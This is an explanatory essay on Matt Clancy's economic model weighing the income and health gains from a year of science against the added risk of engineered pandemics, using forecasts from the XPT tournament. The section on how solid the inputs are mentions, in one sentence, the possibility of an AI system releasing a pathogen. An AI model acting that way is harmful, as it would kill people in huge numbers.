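# Matt Clancy's model of faster science and the risk of engineered pandemics

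## The question Clancy asked and how the model frames it

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), by Matt Clancy, is an economic study of whether the world gains or loses when science moves faster. Clancy weighs the gains in income and health that a year of research eventually brings against the harm if the same research let more people engineer pandemics. He published the first version in 2023 and a revision in May 2024, whose figures replace the earlier ones.

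Clancy is an economist with a doctorate from Iowa State University. According to his staff page, Coefficient Giving's *Matt Clancy*, he joined the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in November 2022 as the first head of its Innovation Policy program, after jobs at the US Department of Agriculture, Iowa State and the Institute for Progress, a think tank. He also writes *New Things Under the Sun*, an ongoing review of academic research on innovation. In March 2025 he took over the new Abundance and Growth Fund, which started with $120 million, and on 18 November 2025 Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving (2025). He still ran the fund in July 2026, when *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) announced the executive who now oversees it. The views in the study are Clancy's own and not necessarily his employer's.

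The Innovation Policy program funded metascience, the study and reform of how societies fund and organize research. A grantee might run randomized trials inside a government science agency, train its program managers, or replicate important new findings. Economists of innovation mostly assume that such work does good if it succeeds. In a May 2024 interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization, Clancy said he had assumed this too and had been frustrated that other people did not.

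One scenario persuaded Clancy that the question deserved an answer after all. Suppose grants to improve peer review make science 10% faster, so that after a decade the world is a year ahead. Suppose also that a cheap genetic engineering technology, open to anyone, therefore arrives in year nine instead of year ten. If people use it to cause pandemics, the grants have caused those deaths to happen a year earlier. The outcome is even worse if advanced AI that could have supplied a defense still arrives in year ten, because the grants have then created a year in which people have the weapon without that defense.

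A negative answer would have redirected Open Philanthropy's grants. The program could have funded unrelated causes such as farm animal welfare, or it could have switched from the speed of science to its direction, by paying for tools and institutions that help people choose which research to pursue. Clancy was explicit that nobody at Open Philanthropy meant to fund "thwarting science in any way".

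A funder can do far more good or harm by changing how productive science is than by funding research directly. Open Philanthropy measures a grant's impact as a multiple, dividing the welfare each dollar produces by the welfare from giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year, roughly a typical American income when it set the benchmark in 2011. Clancy's preferred multiple for the average dollar of science is about 70x, which is too low for Open Philanthropy to fund science in general. But the world spends about $360 billion a year on science. If $1 billion a year of metascience made that spending 10% more productive (a figure Clancy made up for illustration), the gain would equal $36 billion of extra research. At 70x, that research would be worth some $2.5 trillion, more than 2,000 times the amount spent on metascience. If the average dollar of science did harm, making science more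 productive would multiply the harm in the same way.

### Why the choice concerns science as a whole

Funders can sometimes support vaccines and avoid dangerous biology. Open Philanthropy is selective in this way where it can be, in its programs on biosecurity and AI. But many of the most valuable reforms cannot be targeted like this. Better peer review improves the selection of every kind of project, and an immigration law that admits more skilled researchers will set general visa criteria that do not depend on whether each applicant's next experiment is safe.

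People also can't predict very far ahead how a discovery will be used. Clancy's example is the large language model. Demand for video games paid for chips that do many calculations in parallel, and people put a huge amount of text online for unrelated reasons. The chips and the text made large language models possible, and people now debate the risks of that technology.

The mathematician John von Neumann had made the general argument in *Can we survive technology?* (1955), a Fortune magazine essay written with nuclear weapons in mind. He knew how classification worked from working on weapons projects and serving on the US Atomic Energy Commission. He wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". He thought military secrecy could last perhaps half a decade, and that any division of a technical field into useful and harmful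 subjects would dissolve within a decade. He argued that a ban on particular technologies would need worldwide enforcement, and that an authority strong enough to enforce it could exist only in a world that had already settled its international quarrels. He also thought prohibition was contrary to the whole spirit of an industrial civilization.

Clancy takes von Neumann's argument seriously but doesn't accept all of it. Von Neumann wanted a lasting separation and dismissed one that would fail in five or ten years, though he allowed that a few years' lead can matter for military secrets. If transformative AI (AI that changes society so much that past economic and health trends are no longer a guide) may be close, a few years can matter much more widely, because a danger delayed that long might never have to be faced under present conditions. Clancy adds that a funder who declines to accelerate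 science is not suppressing anything, so von Neumann's doubts about prohibition do not apply to that choice. He keeps the essay's claim that a funder of broad reforms has to accept or refuse the whole bundle.

### Why biology and not AI

Clancy left AI risk out because companies, working mostly outside academic science, set the pace of AI. Fundamental advances in the life sciences still come predominantly from the universities and institutes that metascience would reform. A grant that improves peer review can therefore plausibly change when a biological discovery is made, and much less plausibly when an AI model is released. Another reason to focus on the life sciences is that they make up a very large part of science.

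Frontier biology has required long training and a team of specialists, and much of their skill has never been written down. This has kept most would-be attackers out. Clancy thinks AI will probably lower that barrier. He also treats AI as the most likely cause of a change so large that the old calculations would no longer apply.

Clancy's division between broad scientific progress and AI progress is reasonable, but the two are not fully separate. Chips for video games ended up speeding up AI, and broad scientific progress could do so just as indirectly. Reforms to science would then also change when transformative AI arrives, though Clancy assumes they do not.

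### The thought experiment and its terms

Clancy puts a value on science by adapting a thought experiment from the economists Ben Jones and Larry Summers, who asked in a 2020 paper what would happen if all research and development stopped for one year. Clancy pauses only science, meaning research into how the world works rather than research into better products. Researchers in science do nothing for a year and then resume. Hardly anyone would notice at first. Decades later, when that year's discoveries would have become technology, incomes and health fall slightly behind the path they would have followed, and in the simplest version of the model they never catch up. The pause also delays dangerous discoveries by a year. The value of a year of science is total welfare without the pause minus total welfare with it.

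The model uses a hypothetical pause in science, which nobody proposes, to measure the value of research. This measure can guide a funder only if the extra research that a reform produces is worth about as much as average research today, as Clancy assumes.

Clancy's model includes a "time of perils", a period in which new biology raises everyone's yearly risk of death. In the main version, it begins about 15 years after 2023, a date Clancy infers from a forecasting tournament. For simplicity, the danger begins all at once, though a gradual rise is more realistic. The peril rate, *d*, is the extra probability each person then faces of dying in an engineered pandemic in a given year. The break-even rate is the value of *d* at which a year of science does as much harm as good. Pandemics that end civilization need a separate rate.

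Clancy's other main idea is the epistemic regime, by which he means a period in which past trends remain a usable guide to the effects of policy. Transformative AI could end the present one, and so could nuclear war, a climate catastrophe, or an accumulation of changes that leaves nobody able to say whether a policy helps or hurts. Each year the regime continues with probability *p*, which Clancy sets at 0.98. Expected welfare from now on is then the sum, over all future years *t*, of

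pᵗ × n(t) × u(t) + (1 − pᵗ) × n̂(t) × û(t)

where *n* is the number of people alive and *u* the welfare of each while the regime lasts, and the same letters with hats stand for people and welfare after it ends. Clancy assumes at first that a pause changes neither the odds of leaving the regime nor life on the other side. The second half of the expression is therefore the same with or without the pause, and it vanishes when he subtracts one total from the other. What remains is a sum in which each year counts a little less than the year before, so *p* works as a discount factor. A benefit 50 years away gets about 36% of the weight of the same benefit today. Clancy does not think people in 50 years matter less. He thinks a forecast of what a science policy will do for them is less likely to hold.

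Clancy gets the 2% yearly chance of change by adding three rough guesses. The largest is 1.6% a year for artificial general intelligence, which he bases on panelists for an Open Philanthropy essay contest, who put the probability of it arriving by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. He adds 0.08% for extinction from causes other than AI, based on the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, and 0.3% for a major break in economic growth. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, objected that history has not changed this drastically every 50 years, as a 2% yearly chance would imply. Clancy agreed, and said he expects the coming decades to be stranger than the past. Answers from the forecasting tournament imply a much lower chance, between 0.05% and 0.7% a year.

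In this model, delay alone has value. If *p* is 0.98, there is about a 74% chance that the present regime is still in force when the danger arrives in 15 years. If it is, delaying the danger by a year gives a one in 50 chance that the regime ends during that year, so that people never face the danger under present conditions. Otherwise, they face it a year later and spend one year less in the time of perils, because the pause does not change when the regime ends.

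The discount also favors pausing. Clancy estimates that the benefits of research take 74 years to reach the average person in the world, and the chance that the regime lasts that long is only about 22%. Someone who expects transformative AI sooner than he does would use a lower *p*, which reduces the distant benefits more than the nearer danger.

All this depends on the danger ending at a date that science does not affect. If the danger ended because researchers found good countermeasures, a one-year pause in science would delay both the start and the end of the dangerous period by a year, leaving its length unchanged.

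### A parent, a child and a grandchild

Clancy illustrates much of the larger model's reasoning with a small example. A parent knows that the time of perils will begin on the day their child is born. The parent cannot prevent it but can delay it by one year by pausing science. Clancy asks whether the parent should do so.

Let *U* be the welfare of a whole life, the same for every generation. Without the pause, the child spends one more year in danger and dies in that year with probability *d*, so the expected loss is *dU*. But a child who dies will have no children, so the grandchild's life is also at stake that year, and the parent who cares about both faces an expected loss of 2*dU*.

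The benefits, on the other hand, arrive too late for the child and go only to the grandchild. Let *x* be the proportional gain in lifetime welfare from higher income and *y* the proportional gain from longer life. When both are small, they add up, and the grandchild gains (*x* + *y*)*U*.

Clancy estimates that a year of science makes everyone about 0.25% richer in every later year. He measures welfare by the logarithm of income, so a given percentage raise is worth the same to rich and poor. He follows Open Philanthropy in valuing a year of healthy life at 2 units, the same as a 1% raise for 200 people for one year. An income gain of 0.25% adds about 0.0025 units to a year worth 2, so *x* is 0.125%.

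For health, Clancy starts from world life expectancy, which was 72.8 years in 2019 and had been rising by about 0.338 years annually. He credits science with about 56% of that rise, or 0.19 years. This is 0.261% of life expectancy, the value he uses for *y*.

The parent should be indifferent when the loss equals the gain:

2dU = (x + y)U

d = (0.125% + 0.261%) / 2 ≈ 0.2%

The family does better with the science than with the pause only if the peril rate is below about 0.2% a year. In a world of 8 billion people, a rate of 0.2% would mean an average of 16 million deaths a year from engineered pandemics alone. Clancy doubts that *x* and *y* are both wrong by more than a factor of two, which puts the break-even rate between 0.1% and 0.4%.

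The answer changes with the number of descendants the parent cares about.

| Last generation counted | Expected loss | Gain | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | dU | none | 0% |
| Grandchild | 2dU | (x + y)U | 0.19% |
| Great-grandchild | 3dU | 2(x + y)U | 0.26% |
| Great-great-grandchild | 4dU | 3(x + y)U | 0.29% |

Each further generation adds one more life to the loss, because that descendant would never exist if the child died, and one more share to the gain. Only the child faces the risk without sharing in the gain, and that one life makes up less of the total as the line of descendants grows. The break-even rate therefore rises toward *x* + *y*, about 0.39%, but never exceeds it.

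This holds only if the benefits last. If later generations would have made the same discoveries anyway, the gains would run out while the possible loss of the whole family line remained, and a longer view could favor the pause. The example also omits the discount factor, *p*. With *p* included, the grandchild's gains count for less than the child's risk because they come later, and the break-even rate falls again.

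## What a year of science is worth, and how much added risk would cancel it

For the whole world, as for the single family, Clancy compares total welfare with and without the pause. A year of healthy life has welfare

u = 2 + ln(y / y₀)

where *y* is average income in that year and *y₀* is average income today. Death has a value of zero. At today's income this gives the 2 units used in the family example. If income grows by 1% a year, a year of life 75 years from now is worth 2.75. This has the awkward implication that saving a life in a richer future does more good than saving one now. Clancy accepts it because the discount factor, *p*, shrinks the future faster than rising income enlarges it.

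### The evidence for the inputs

US income per person has grown by about 2% a year since the 1950s. Following the economist Chad Jones, Clancy attributes about half of that growth to changes that cannot go on forever, such as more schooling and a larger share of people in work. The other 1% a year comes from technology, and Clancy has to decide how much of it would disappear if science stopped for a year.

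In a 1994 survey, R&D managers at large companies said about 20% of their projects depended on public research. In 2018, about 26% of US patents directly cited a scientific article. The share rises to about 61% if it includes patents that build on other science-based patents. A 1990 study of manufacturing attributed well over half of productivity growth to science, but Clancy gives it little weight because its data and methods are old.

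From this he assumes that 24% of inventions rest directly on science and are worth 25% more than the average invention, so that they make up 30% of technological progress. A year without science would cost half of that progress. Another 50% rests on science indirectly and would slow by a fifth:

30% × 50% + 50% × 20% = 25%

Technology-driven growth therefore drops from 1% to 0.75% for one year. The survey and the patent counts are evidence, but the half and the fifth are guesses, as Clancy more or less admits. He reasons that inventors can keep using older discoveries for a while. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he compared science to restocking a pond, which people can overfish for a year without ruining it. But he thinks ending science for good would eventually almost stop technological progress.

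The evidence on health is thinner. Studies of falling child mortality attribute 68% to 80% of the decline to "technical progress", but that label covers everything not explained by income, education and the number of doctors. Clancy cautiously attributes 50% of all health gains directly to science and the rest to economic growth. Science also produces an eighth of that growth (0.25 of 2 percentage points), so its total share of health gains is 50% + 50% × 12.5%, or about 56%.

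The 74-year delay in the benefits has two parts. Patent citations and studies of research spending both suggest about 20 years from a discovery to a working technology in a rich country. Clancy estimates how far the average person in the world lags behind the rich countries. At its usual growth rate of 2.2% a year, world income per person in 2019 would have taken 62 years to reach the American level of that year. World life expectancy in 2019 was about what the United States had in 1976. Averaging over several countries and decades gives lags of 60 years for income and 48 for health, and Clancy uses the midpoint, 54. The danger has no such lag, because a pandemic that starts in a rich country reaches the others within weeks or months.

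The last input is the cost of a year of science, which is $357 billion. The world spent roughly $2.3 trillion on research and development in 2019, and about 15.5% of that went to basic research. A dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year raises the logarithm of their income by about 1/50,000. Clancy therefore calculates the impact multiple by dividing the welfare from a year of science by 357 billion and multiplying by 50,000.

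### Four effects in the simple model

In the simple health model, world population grows by 0.6% a year. Without a time of perils, the value of a year of science is the sum of three terms:

Income: N × L′ × 0.0025

Health: N × 2.75 × (L − L′)

Interaction: N × 0.01 × (L² − L′²)

*N* is the number of people expected to be alive in year 74 with the present regime still in force. Starting from today's population, that is 8.05 billion × (0.98 × 1.006)⁷⁴, or about 2.8 billion. *L* is the number of later life-years for each of those people, discounted by *p*, and is about 69.8. *L′* is the same number after a pause, about 69.7. The income term is then 2.8 billion × 69.7 × 0.0025, or about 490 million units of welfare, which converts to roughly 68x.

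The health term is worth 175x, even though *L* and *L′* differ by only 0.16 of a life-year, because it includes an effect on population growth. Clancy assumes that birth and death rates fall in step, which keeps population growth constant. A pause leaves the death rate slightly above its old path forever but does not change the birth rate, so population growth is lower in every later year. This tiny difference in growth compounds into a great many people. The interaction term, 88x, arises because these extra people live in a richer world.

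A positive peril rate adds a fourth effect. An extra year of science exposes everyone to one more year of danger, and the resulting loss is *d* times the welfare expected between the start of the danger and the arrival of the benefits. The danger also reduces the other three effects, because fewer people survive to enjoy the gains.

Clancy misstates population growth during a pause in science. He assumes that science produces 56% of the yearly fall in the death rate, so a pause should lower growth from 0.6% to about 0.5958%. He prints 0.5967%, which results from subtracting the 44% that survives the pause instead of the 56% that is lost. Correcting this raises the health effect from 175x to about 224x, the total from 331x to about 405x, and the break-even rate from 0.15% to about 0.18%. The error therefore understates the value of science under Clancy's own assumptions. It does not affect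 his preferred model, which applies the 56% correctly.

### Why the preferred value is so much lower

Clancy built the realistic health model because he distrusted the assumption that population growth changes permanently. Demographers do not expect such a change, and assuming one makes the answer depend on people who will live centuries from now. It also means counting a person who is never born as a loss equal to a person who dies early, which many people would reject.

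In the realistic model, 130 million people are born every year whether or not science pauses, so a pause can do harm only through earlier deaths and lower incomes. Survival rates come from US Social Security tables, shifted to match world life expectancy, and the gains shrink as more people approach a maximum age of 120. Population levels off near 13 billion. A one-year pause delays health progress by about seven months. Clancy computes the result with a program because no simple formula covers all these factors.

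| Model and peril rate | Peril | Income | Health | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, no peril | 0 | 68x | 175x | 88x | 331x |
| Simple, 0.1545% a year | −127x | 56x | 34x | 37x | 0 |
| Realistic, no peril | 0 | 39x | 25x | 5x | 69x |
| Realistic, 0.1315% a year | −61x | 37x | 20x | 4x | 0 |

Most of the gap comes from health, whose direct effect falls by more than 80%. But the break-even rate falls by only about 15%, because the harm from the danger shrinks too. Delaying the danger by a year leaves the population slightly larger forever in the simple model, whereas in the realistic model it helps only the people alive at the time.

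Either rate would be terrible. At 0.1545%, engineered pandemics would kill about one and a half times as many people each year as Covid-19 did in 2021. Clancy uses far lower forecasts. The tournament's superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records, put the rate at 0.0021% a year, and its biosecurity specialists put it at 0.0385%. When the danger starts matters less than you might expect. If it began next year instead of in 15 years, the simple model would still break even at 0.132%.

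Clancy prefers the realistic model partly because its population path resembles actual projections and it relies less on the very distant future. He also finds its balance between health and income more believable. The economist William Nordhaus found that gains in life expectancy were worth about as much as gains in all other consumption, whereas the simple model makes health two and a half times as valuable as income. But anyone who counts additional people as a benefit should think the realistic figure too low, and Clancy suspects that the truth lies between the two models' figures. His rounding varies, from roughly 70x in his summary to about 60x in his closing discussion.

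The preferred value in the 2023 version was 220x. That version left out the slow spread of technology around the world, and adding those lags is the main reason the new figure is lower. Nearly all of the drop comes from discounting. At 2% a year, a benefit delayed by another 54 years keeps 34% of its weight, and 34% of 220x is about 74x. The 2023 version also put the break-even rate higher, at 0.2% to 0.5% a year.

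Even 70x is hard to judge by intuition, so Clancy tried the framework on himself. He was 40, and technological progress of 1% a year implied that his life would be 20% to 30% better than it would have been at the same age 40 years earlier. He listed remote work, online shopping, audiobooks, mRNA vaccines and many smaller things, and found the figure plausible. Rodriguez mostly agreed but wondered whether people who are already comfortable can become that much happier. That doubt bears on the income effect, which uses a logarithm and so counts each further 1% of income as worth the same as the last, however rich people become.

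Outside experts wrote three evaluations of the study later in 2024 for The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research. These included Mike Hinge's *Evaluation 1 of “The Returns to Science”* (2024) and Gregory Lewis's *Evaluation 3 of “The Returns to Science”* (2024). The review covered replication, the economic and biological inputs, the model's structure and possible robustness checks. Clancy responded in December with *Authors’ response to Unjournal evaluations of “The Returns to Science”* (2024).

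### How long past trends will hold

An error in the discount factor matters more than one in the income or health gains, because it compounds over 74 years.

The largest of the three guesses behind the 2% is the 1.6% a year for artificial general intelligence. The contest panelists' lowest figure, a 10% chance by 2043, works out to about 0.5% a year over 20 years (one minus the twentieth root of 0.9). Their highest, 45%, works out to about 2.9% a year. Clancy's 1.6% implies a 27.5% chance by 2043, halfway between the panelists' two figures. For other extinction risks, he takes Toby Ord's estimate of one in six for all causes this century, subtracts Ord's one in ten for AI, and spreads the remaining one in 15 over the years to 2100, which gives 0.08% a year. The 0.3% for an economic break comes from the economist Thomas Philippon, who found only one lasting break in productivity growth since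 the Industrial Revolution, in the 1930s. Clancy counts that as one break in about 300 years. For comparison, the charity evaluator GiveWell uses 1.4% a year for a similar kind of uncertainty.

Clancy doubts that AI-driven growth will provide a route out of the regime, though other people take that possibility very seriously. Tom Davidson, a former colleague, had argued on the same podcast that AI able to do all cognitive work could make the economy grow by 20% a year or more. Standard growth models support his argument, because they tie progress to the number of researchers and AI could supply enormous numbers of them. Clancy gave such growth a 10% to 20% chance.

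He explained his doubts with the example of an invention that requires 1,000 tasks, from basic theory to manufacturing and persuading people to use the product. AI could speed this up in three ways. It could put vast effort into the tasks that machines already do, it could take over most of the remaining tasks and free people for the rest, or it could take over everything, after which machines would keep building better machines.

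Clancy thinks the world has already tried the first. Computing power grew enormously for decades without a noticeable jump in economic growth, which suggests that abundance in some tasks does little to make up for scarcity in others. The second runs into what he calls frictions. A drug trial takes as long as the drug takes to work, people need retraining, workers may refuse to hand over data that would make them redundant, and both sides of a legal dispute can use AI to delay each other. He expects the third to take so long that society will already be rich by then, and rich people may spend their money on things they want from other humans, just as people now pay to see a singer whose songs they can stream.

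Clancy's best evidence is the growth of the many countries that lag about 50 years behind the technological frontier and could copy existing technology. Even the most successful of them have grown by around 10% a year, not by a sustained 20%. The United States would be in the same position if AI gave it the blueprints for the next 50 years of technology.

Rodriguez told Clancy that Davidson would probably answer that people and AI systems will direct their effort at whatever frictions hold growth back, for example by running many experiments in parallel. Clancy replied that strong incentives have often failed to solve hard problems quickly. He also named evidence that would change his mind, such as rapid adoption of AI across many industries, or scientific teams getting smaller as researchers hand work to machines. Progress in language models had already shifted his view somewhat.

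The comparison with poorer countries is a good reason to doubt growth of 20%, though they often lack the institutions that would let the United States use new blueprints. It is a weaker defense of *p* = 0.98, because growth of 10%, or even the 5% he said would already amaze him, could be enough to end the present regime. The argument also depends on technology continuing to spread slowly. If AI shortened the 54-year lag, the benefits of science would arrive sooner and be worth more.

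### Testing the discount factor

In the interview, Clancy defended 2% as a humble choice but conceded that someone could ask why he hadn't picked 5%. The table below shows how that choice affects the simple model's results. The figures for 0.97 and below are calculated from Clancy's formula, using his published values for every other input.

| p | Chance the regime ends within 20 years | Value with no peril | Break-even rate |
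|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 33% | 331x | 0.15% |
| 0.97 | 46% | 54x | 0.064% |
| 0.96 | 56% | 14x | 0.029% |
| 0.95 | 64% | 4x | 0.014% |

At 0.95 instead of 0.98, the value of science falls by almost 99% and the break-even rate by about 90%. The danger begins in 15 years, when it still has about 60% of the weight it had at 0.98, but the benefits begin in 74 years and keep at most a tenth of theirs. The realistic model's benefits start equally late, so its 69x must fall below 7x. The $2.5 trillion gain in Clancy's metascience example would then shrink to less than $250 billion, which is still a very large return on $1 billion if the danger is small enough to ignore.

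The danger matters more at these values of *p*, however. With *p* at 0.98, both groups' forecasts are comfortably below the break-even rate. At 0.96, the specialists' 0.0385% is above it, so the pause would be worthwhile under the simple model if they are right. The superforecasters' 0.0021% stays below it even at 0.95. It doesn't take an extreme view to bring *p* close to 0.96. The most confident of Open Philanthropy's panelists, who gave their odds in 2023, would put *p* at about 0.967 once Clancy's other two risks are added, and the simple model's 331x would then shrink to about a tenth of that figure.

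At *p* = 0.99, the formula gives about 13,000x. Above roughly 0.994, population growth exceeds the discount and the value of science becomes infinite, so the simple model doesn't work for most of the range that Clancy derives from the forecasting tournament. This is another reason to prefer the realistic model, in which population stops growing. Clancy calls 0.98 conservative because it favors the pause more than the tournament's figures would, though it favors science compared with the views of people who expect transformative AI within a decade or two.

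## Forecasts of engineered pandemics and how far to trust them

Clancy takes his two peril rates from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to Bridget Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* (2023), 169 people took part, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Of the experts, 14 worked on biological risk. The tournament had 59 questions, and most participants spent dozens of hours on it.

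Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed the questions in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their answers. Next, the organizers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and the merged teams debated and revised again. Finally, everyone saw what other teams had concluded and could revise once more. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for decades, so the organizers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. On some questions, they also rewarded people for predicting other participants' answers.

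Two questions concerned a pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years. These were the median final answers:

| Kind of pandemic | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered | Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Engineered | Domain experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |
| Natural | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.69% | 3.62% |
| Natural | Domain experts | 1% | 5% | 8.14% |

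Clancy converts these forecasts into average yearly risks. The superforecasters' answers imply that the risk of an engineered pandemic rises from 0.04% before 2030 to 0.06% between 2030 and 2050, while the risk of a natural one falls slightly. The experts' answers imply a rise from 0.18% to 0.35% for engineered pandemics and a smaller rise for natural ones. Clancy thinks this pattern suggests a time of perils. He calls the tournament the gold standard for estimating such risks, and told 80,000 Hours that his study would have been far worse without it.

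### From a forecast to a yearly risk of death

The peril rate applies only while the present epistemic regime lasts, but the XPT's forecasts also reflect beliefs about how long the regime will last. Someone who expects AI to transform society by 2060 may give pandemics a low probability only because they expect the danger to be over by then.

To correct for this, Clancy estimates how likely each group thought it was that the regime would end by 2100. He adds the chance of extinction from causes other than engineered pathogens to the chance that the world economy grows by more than 15% in at least one year, which he treats as a sign of transformative AI. The total is 3.65% for superforecasters (0.9% + 2.75%) and 30.1% for experts (5.1% + 25%), though the 25% came from the AI experts and not the biosecurity experts. He then assumes that no pandemics happen after the regime ends and scales up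 the forecasts. The experts' forecast rises from 10.25% to 14.62%, while the superforecasters' 4% hardly changes.

Clancy next supposes that the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic stays at one level until some year in the 2030s and then jumps to a higher one. The forecast for 2030 fixes the lower level. The higher level depends on when the jump comes, because a later jump leaves fewer years to hold all the risk that people expected by 2050. Clancy wants a high figure, so as not to understate the danger, but not one that swings wildly with the chosen date. He settles on 2038 for superforecasters and 2037 for experts. In the experts' case, 14 years at the lower rate and 13 at the higher rate *q* must together match the adjusted forecast of 9.06% by 2050:

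(1 − 0.0018)¹⁴ × (1 − q)¹³ = 1 − 0.0906

This gives a *q* of about 0.53%, which is the figure in Clancy's text. His table and all his later steps use 0.58%.

The last step is to assign deaths. Clancy assumes that a pandemic killing between 1% and 10% of humanity kills 2% on average, and that a worse one short of extinction kills 20%. He gets the mix from a separate survey, in which superforecasters gave a 0.85% chance of an engineered pandemic killing over 10% of humanity by 2100 and a 0.01% chance of one causing extinction. The experts gave 4% and 1%. He also assumes that nobody can cause extinction this way until the time of perils begins, so all of the extinction risk falls in the years after the jump. For experts, the yearly risk of death in the time of perils is then

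0.49% × 2% + 0.067% × 20% + 0.023% × 100% ≈ 0.046%

Subtracting the risk that already exists before the jump leaves the peril rate, *d*.

| Yearly figure | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic, before the jump | 0.04% | 0.18% |
| Engineered pandemic, after the jump | 0.08% | 0.58% |
| Risk of death, before the jump | 0.0020% | 0.0075% |
| Risk of death, after the jump | 0.0041% | 0.0460% |
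| Peril rate, d | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Extinction rate, d_x | 0.00016% | 0.02286% |

Using 0.53% instead of 0.58% would lower the experts' *d* only to about 0.036%. Extinction matters more to the calculation. It accounts for almost 60% of the experts' *d* but about 8% of the superforecasters', and without it the two groups' rates would differ by a factor of eight instead of 18. The method also excludes deaths from pandemics that kill less than 1% of humanity, such as an engineered outbreak as deadly as Covid-19, which makes both rates a little too low.

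With today's population, the superforecasters' rate means about 170,000 extra deaths in an average year and the experts' rate about 3.1 million. Clancy compares these figures with Covid-19, which caused roughly 10 million excess deaths in 2021. He rounds the 2021 death rate down to 0.1% and calculates that the superforecasters expect an extra toll of that size every 48 years and the experts every 2.5 years. Without the rounding, the intervals are about 60 years and a little over three years.

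Both rates are below the realistic model's break-even rate of 0.1315%. The superforecasters' rate lowers the value of science in that model from 69x to 68x, and the experts' rate lowers it to 48x. In the simple model, the value falls from 331x to 326x and 239x, respectively. The superforecasters' rate would have to be about 60 times higher to cancel the benefits of science, but the experts' rate would have to be only 3.4 times higher, which is not a large margin for a number that depends on so many assumptions. The comparison also counts only the deaths in a pandemic that ends civilization, not the loss of the long-run future.

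### How solid the inputs are

There were only 14 biosecurity experts, and they were not typical of their field. Eight were graduate students. The organizers had recruited partly through groups concerned with existential risk, and Williams thinks these experts were probably more worried about catastrophe than, say, attendees at a global health security conference.

The extinction forecasts are even weaker evidence. The organizers feared that written arguments about how a pathogen could kill everyone might themselves be dangerous, so they kept those questions out of the tournament and put them in surveys before and after it, where participants gave no reasons for their answers. Only seven of the 14 biosecurity experts completed the final survey, so the experts' *d_x*, which makes up more than half of their *d*, depends on the median of seven people's answers. Clancy trusts the XPT largely because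 its forecasts had survived debate, but participants did not debate the extinction forecasts directly. The tournament also did not bring the two groups closer together on extinction. Between the two surveys, the superforecasters cut their estimate from 0.1% to 0.01%, while the experts stayed at about 1%.

Some of the experts' answers are hard to reconcile. Their median forecast for the number of bioweapon attacks killing over 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, for both state and non-state attacks. Yet they gave an 8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill at least 80 million people by then. Superforecasters thought such a pandemic was less likely but expected more of these attacks. Williams suggests that the experts may not have connected their answers, or may have had other causes in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen. An accident with an engineered pathogen is another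 possible cause, although the experts expected slightly fewer deadly laboratory escapes than the superforecasters did.

Clancy calls the evidence for a jump in risk weak, because the changes over time are much smaller than the disagreements among forecasters. If there is no jump, science brings no new danger forward and is easier to justify. He also keeps the danger at its higher level for as long as the regime lasts, although the experts' adjusted forecasts imply that the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic falls from 0.41% before 2050 to 0.13% afterwards. This makes science look worse than it would under those forecasts.

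Clancy's treatment of the most worried experts has the opposite effect. At least two of them put the chance of an engineered pandemic by 2100 above 25%. Clancy tested a similar forecast of 5% by 2030, 10% by 2050 and 25% by 2100. It implies a yearly risk that starts at about 0.75%, falls to 0.34% and rises again to 0.64%, which doesn't fit a jump in the 2030s. He concludes that such people are best understood as believing that the time of perils has already begun, so a pause could no longer delay it. That may be right, but it makes the most alarming forecasts support faster science. The forecasters may instead have been inconsistent about dates but meant what they said about the size of the danger.

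### Superforecasters or experts

Clancy thinks there is about a three in four chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth, especially about extinction. His first argument draws on how well participants predicted other people's answers, which they were rewarded for doing. Superforecasters in the top fifth at this put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 0.4%, while those in the bottom fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Clancy infers that the people who best understood the opposing arguments were less worried.

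But someone can know what others think about a risk without knowing how large it is. People with unusual views often overestimate how many others share them, so they would score badly on this measure even if they were right. Engineered pandemics also made up only a small part of the extinction risk that the experts and the superforecasters each saw. Even the best predictors among the experts were almost three times as worried as the best predictors among the superforecasters.

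Clancy also suspects that the experts are generally pessimistic. The third of participants most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance that an asteroid, a supervolcano or a similar natural disaster would kill over 10% of humanity by 2100. The least worried third gave 0.01%. AI has no bearing on these disasters, so temperament probably explains part of the gap. Clancy finds it plausible that pessimists choose to study catastrophes, but he sees no similar reason for optimists to do well in forecasting tournaments, where forecasts are checked against events.

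However, short-run tournaments mostly ask about a world in which little changes, so they can reward people for betting on the status quo, and a forecaster could win for years without learning anything about rare disasters. Williams reports that the two groups nearly agreed on the chance of a natural pandemic killing over 10% of humanity, with superforecasters at 1% and experts at 0.85%. (Clancy's table gives the experts 1.5%, which is still close.) But they differed a hundredfold on extinction from an engineered pathogen, so something specific to engineered pathogens, rather than the experts' general pessimism, must account for much of that difference.

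Clancy's remaining evidence, which he admits is scant, is about forecasters' track records. The economist David Rhys Bernard asked academics and superforecasters to predict the effects of development programs two to nine years later. The two groups' best guesses were about equally accurate, but the superforecasters were better at judging the range of likely results. In a 2014 report led by Gary Ackerman, experts estimated how likely various groups were to attempt biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. Their low, middle and high estimates added up to 1.23, 2.75 and 5.4 attacks, respectively, and apparently there was one.

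A single attack in a decade is weak evidence about which estimates were best. If attacks are independent and the true expected number is 2.75, there is still about a 24% chance of one or none in a decade. That chance is only about 3% under the high estimates, so the result counts against them, but it barely helps distinguish the low estimates from the middle ones. It is even weaker evidence about pandemics that kill tens of millions.

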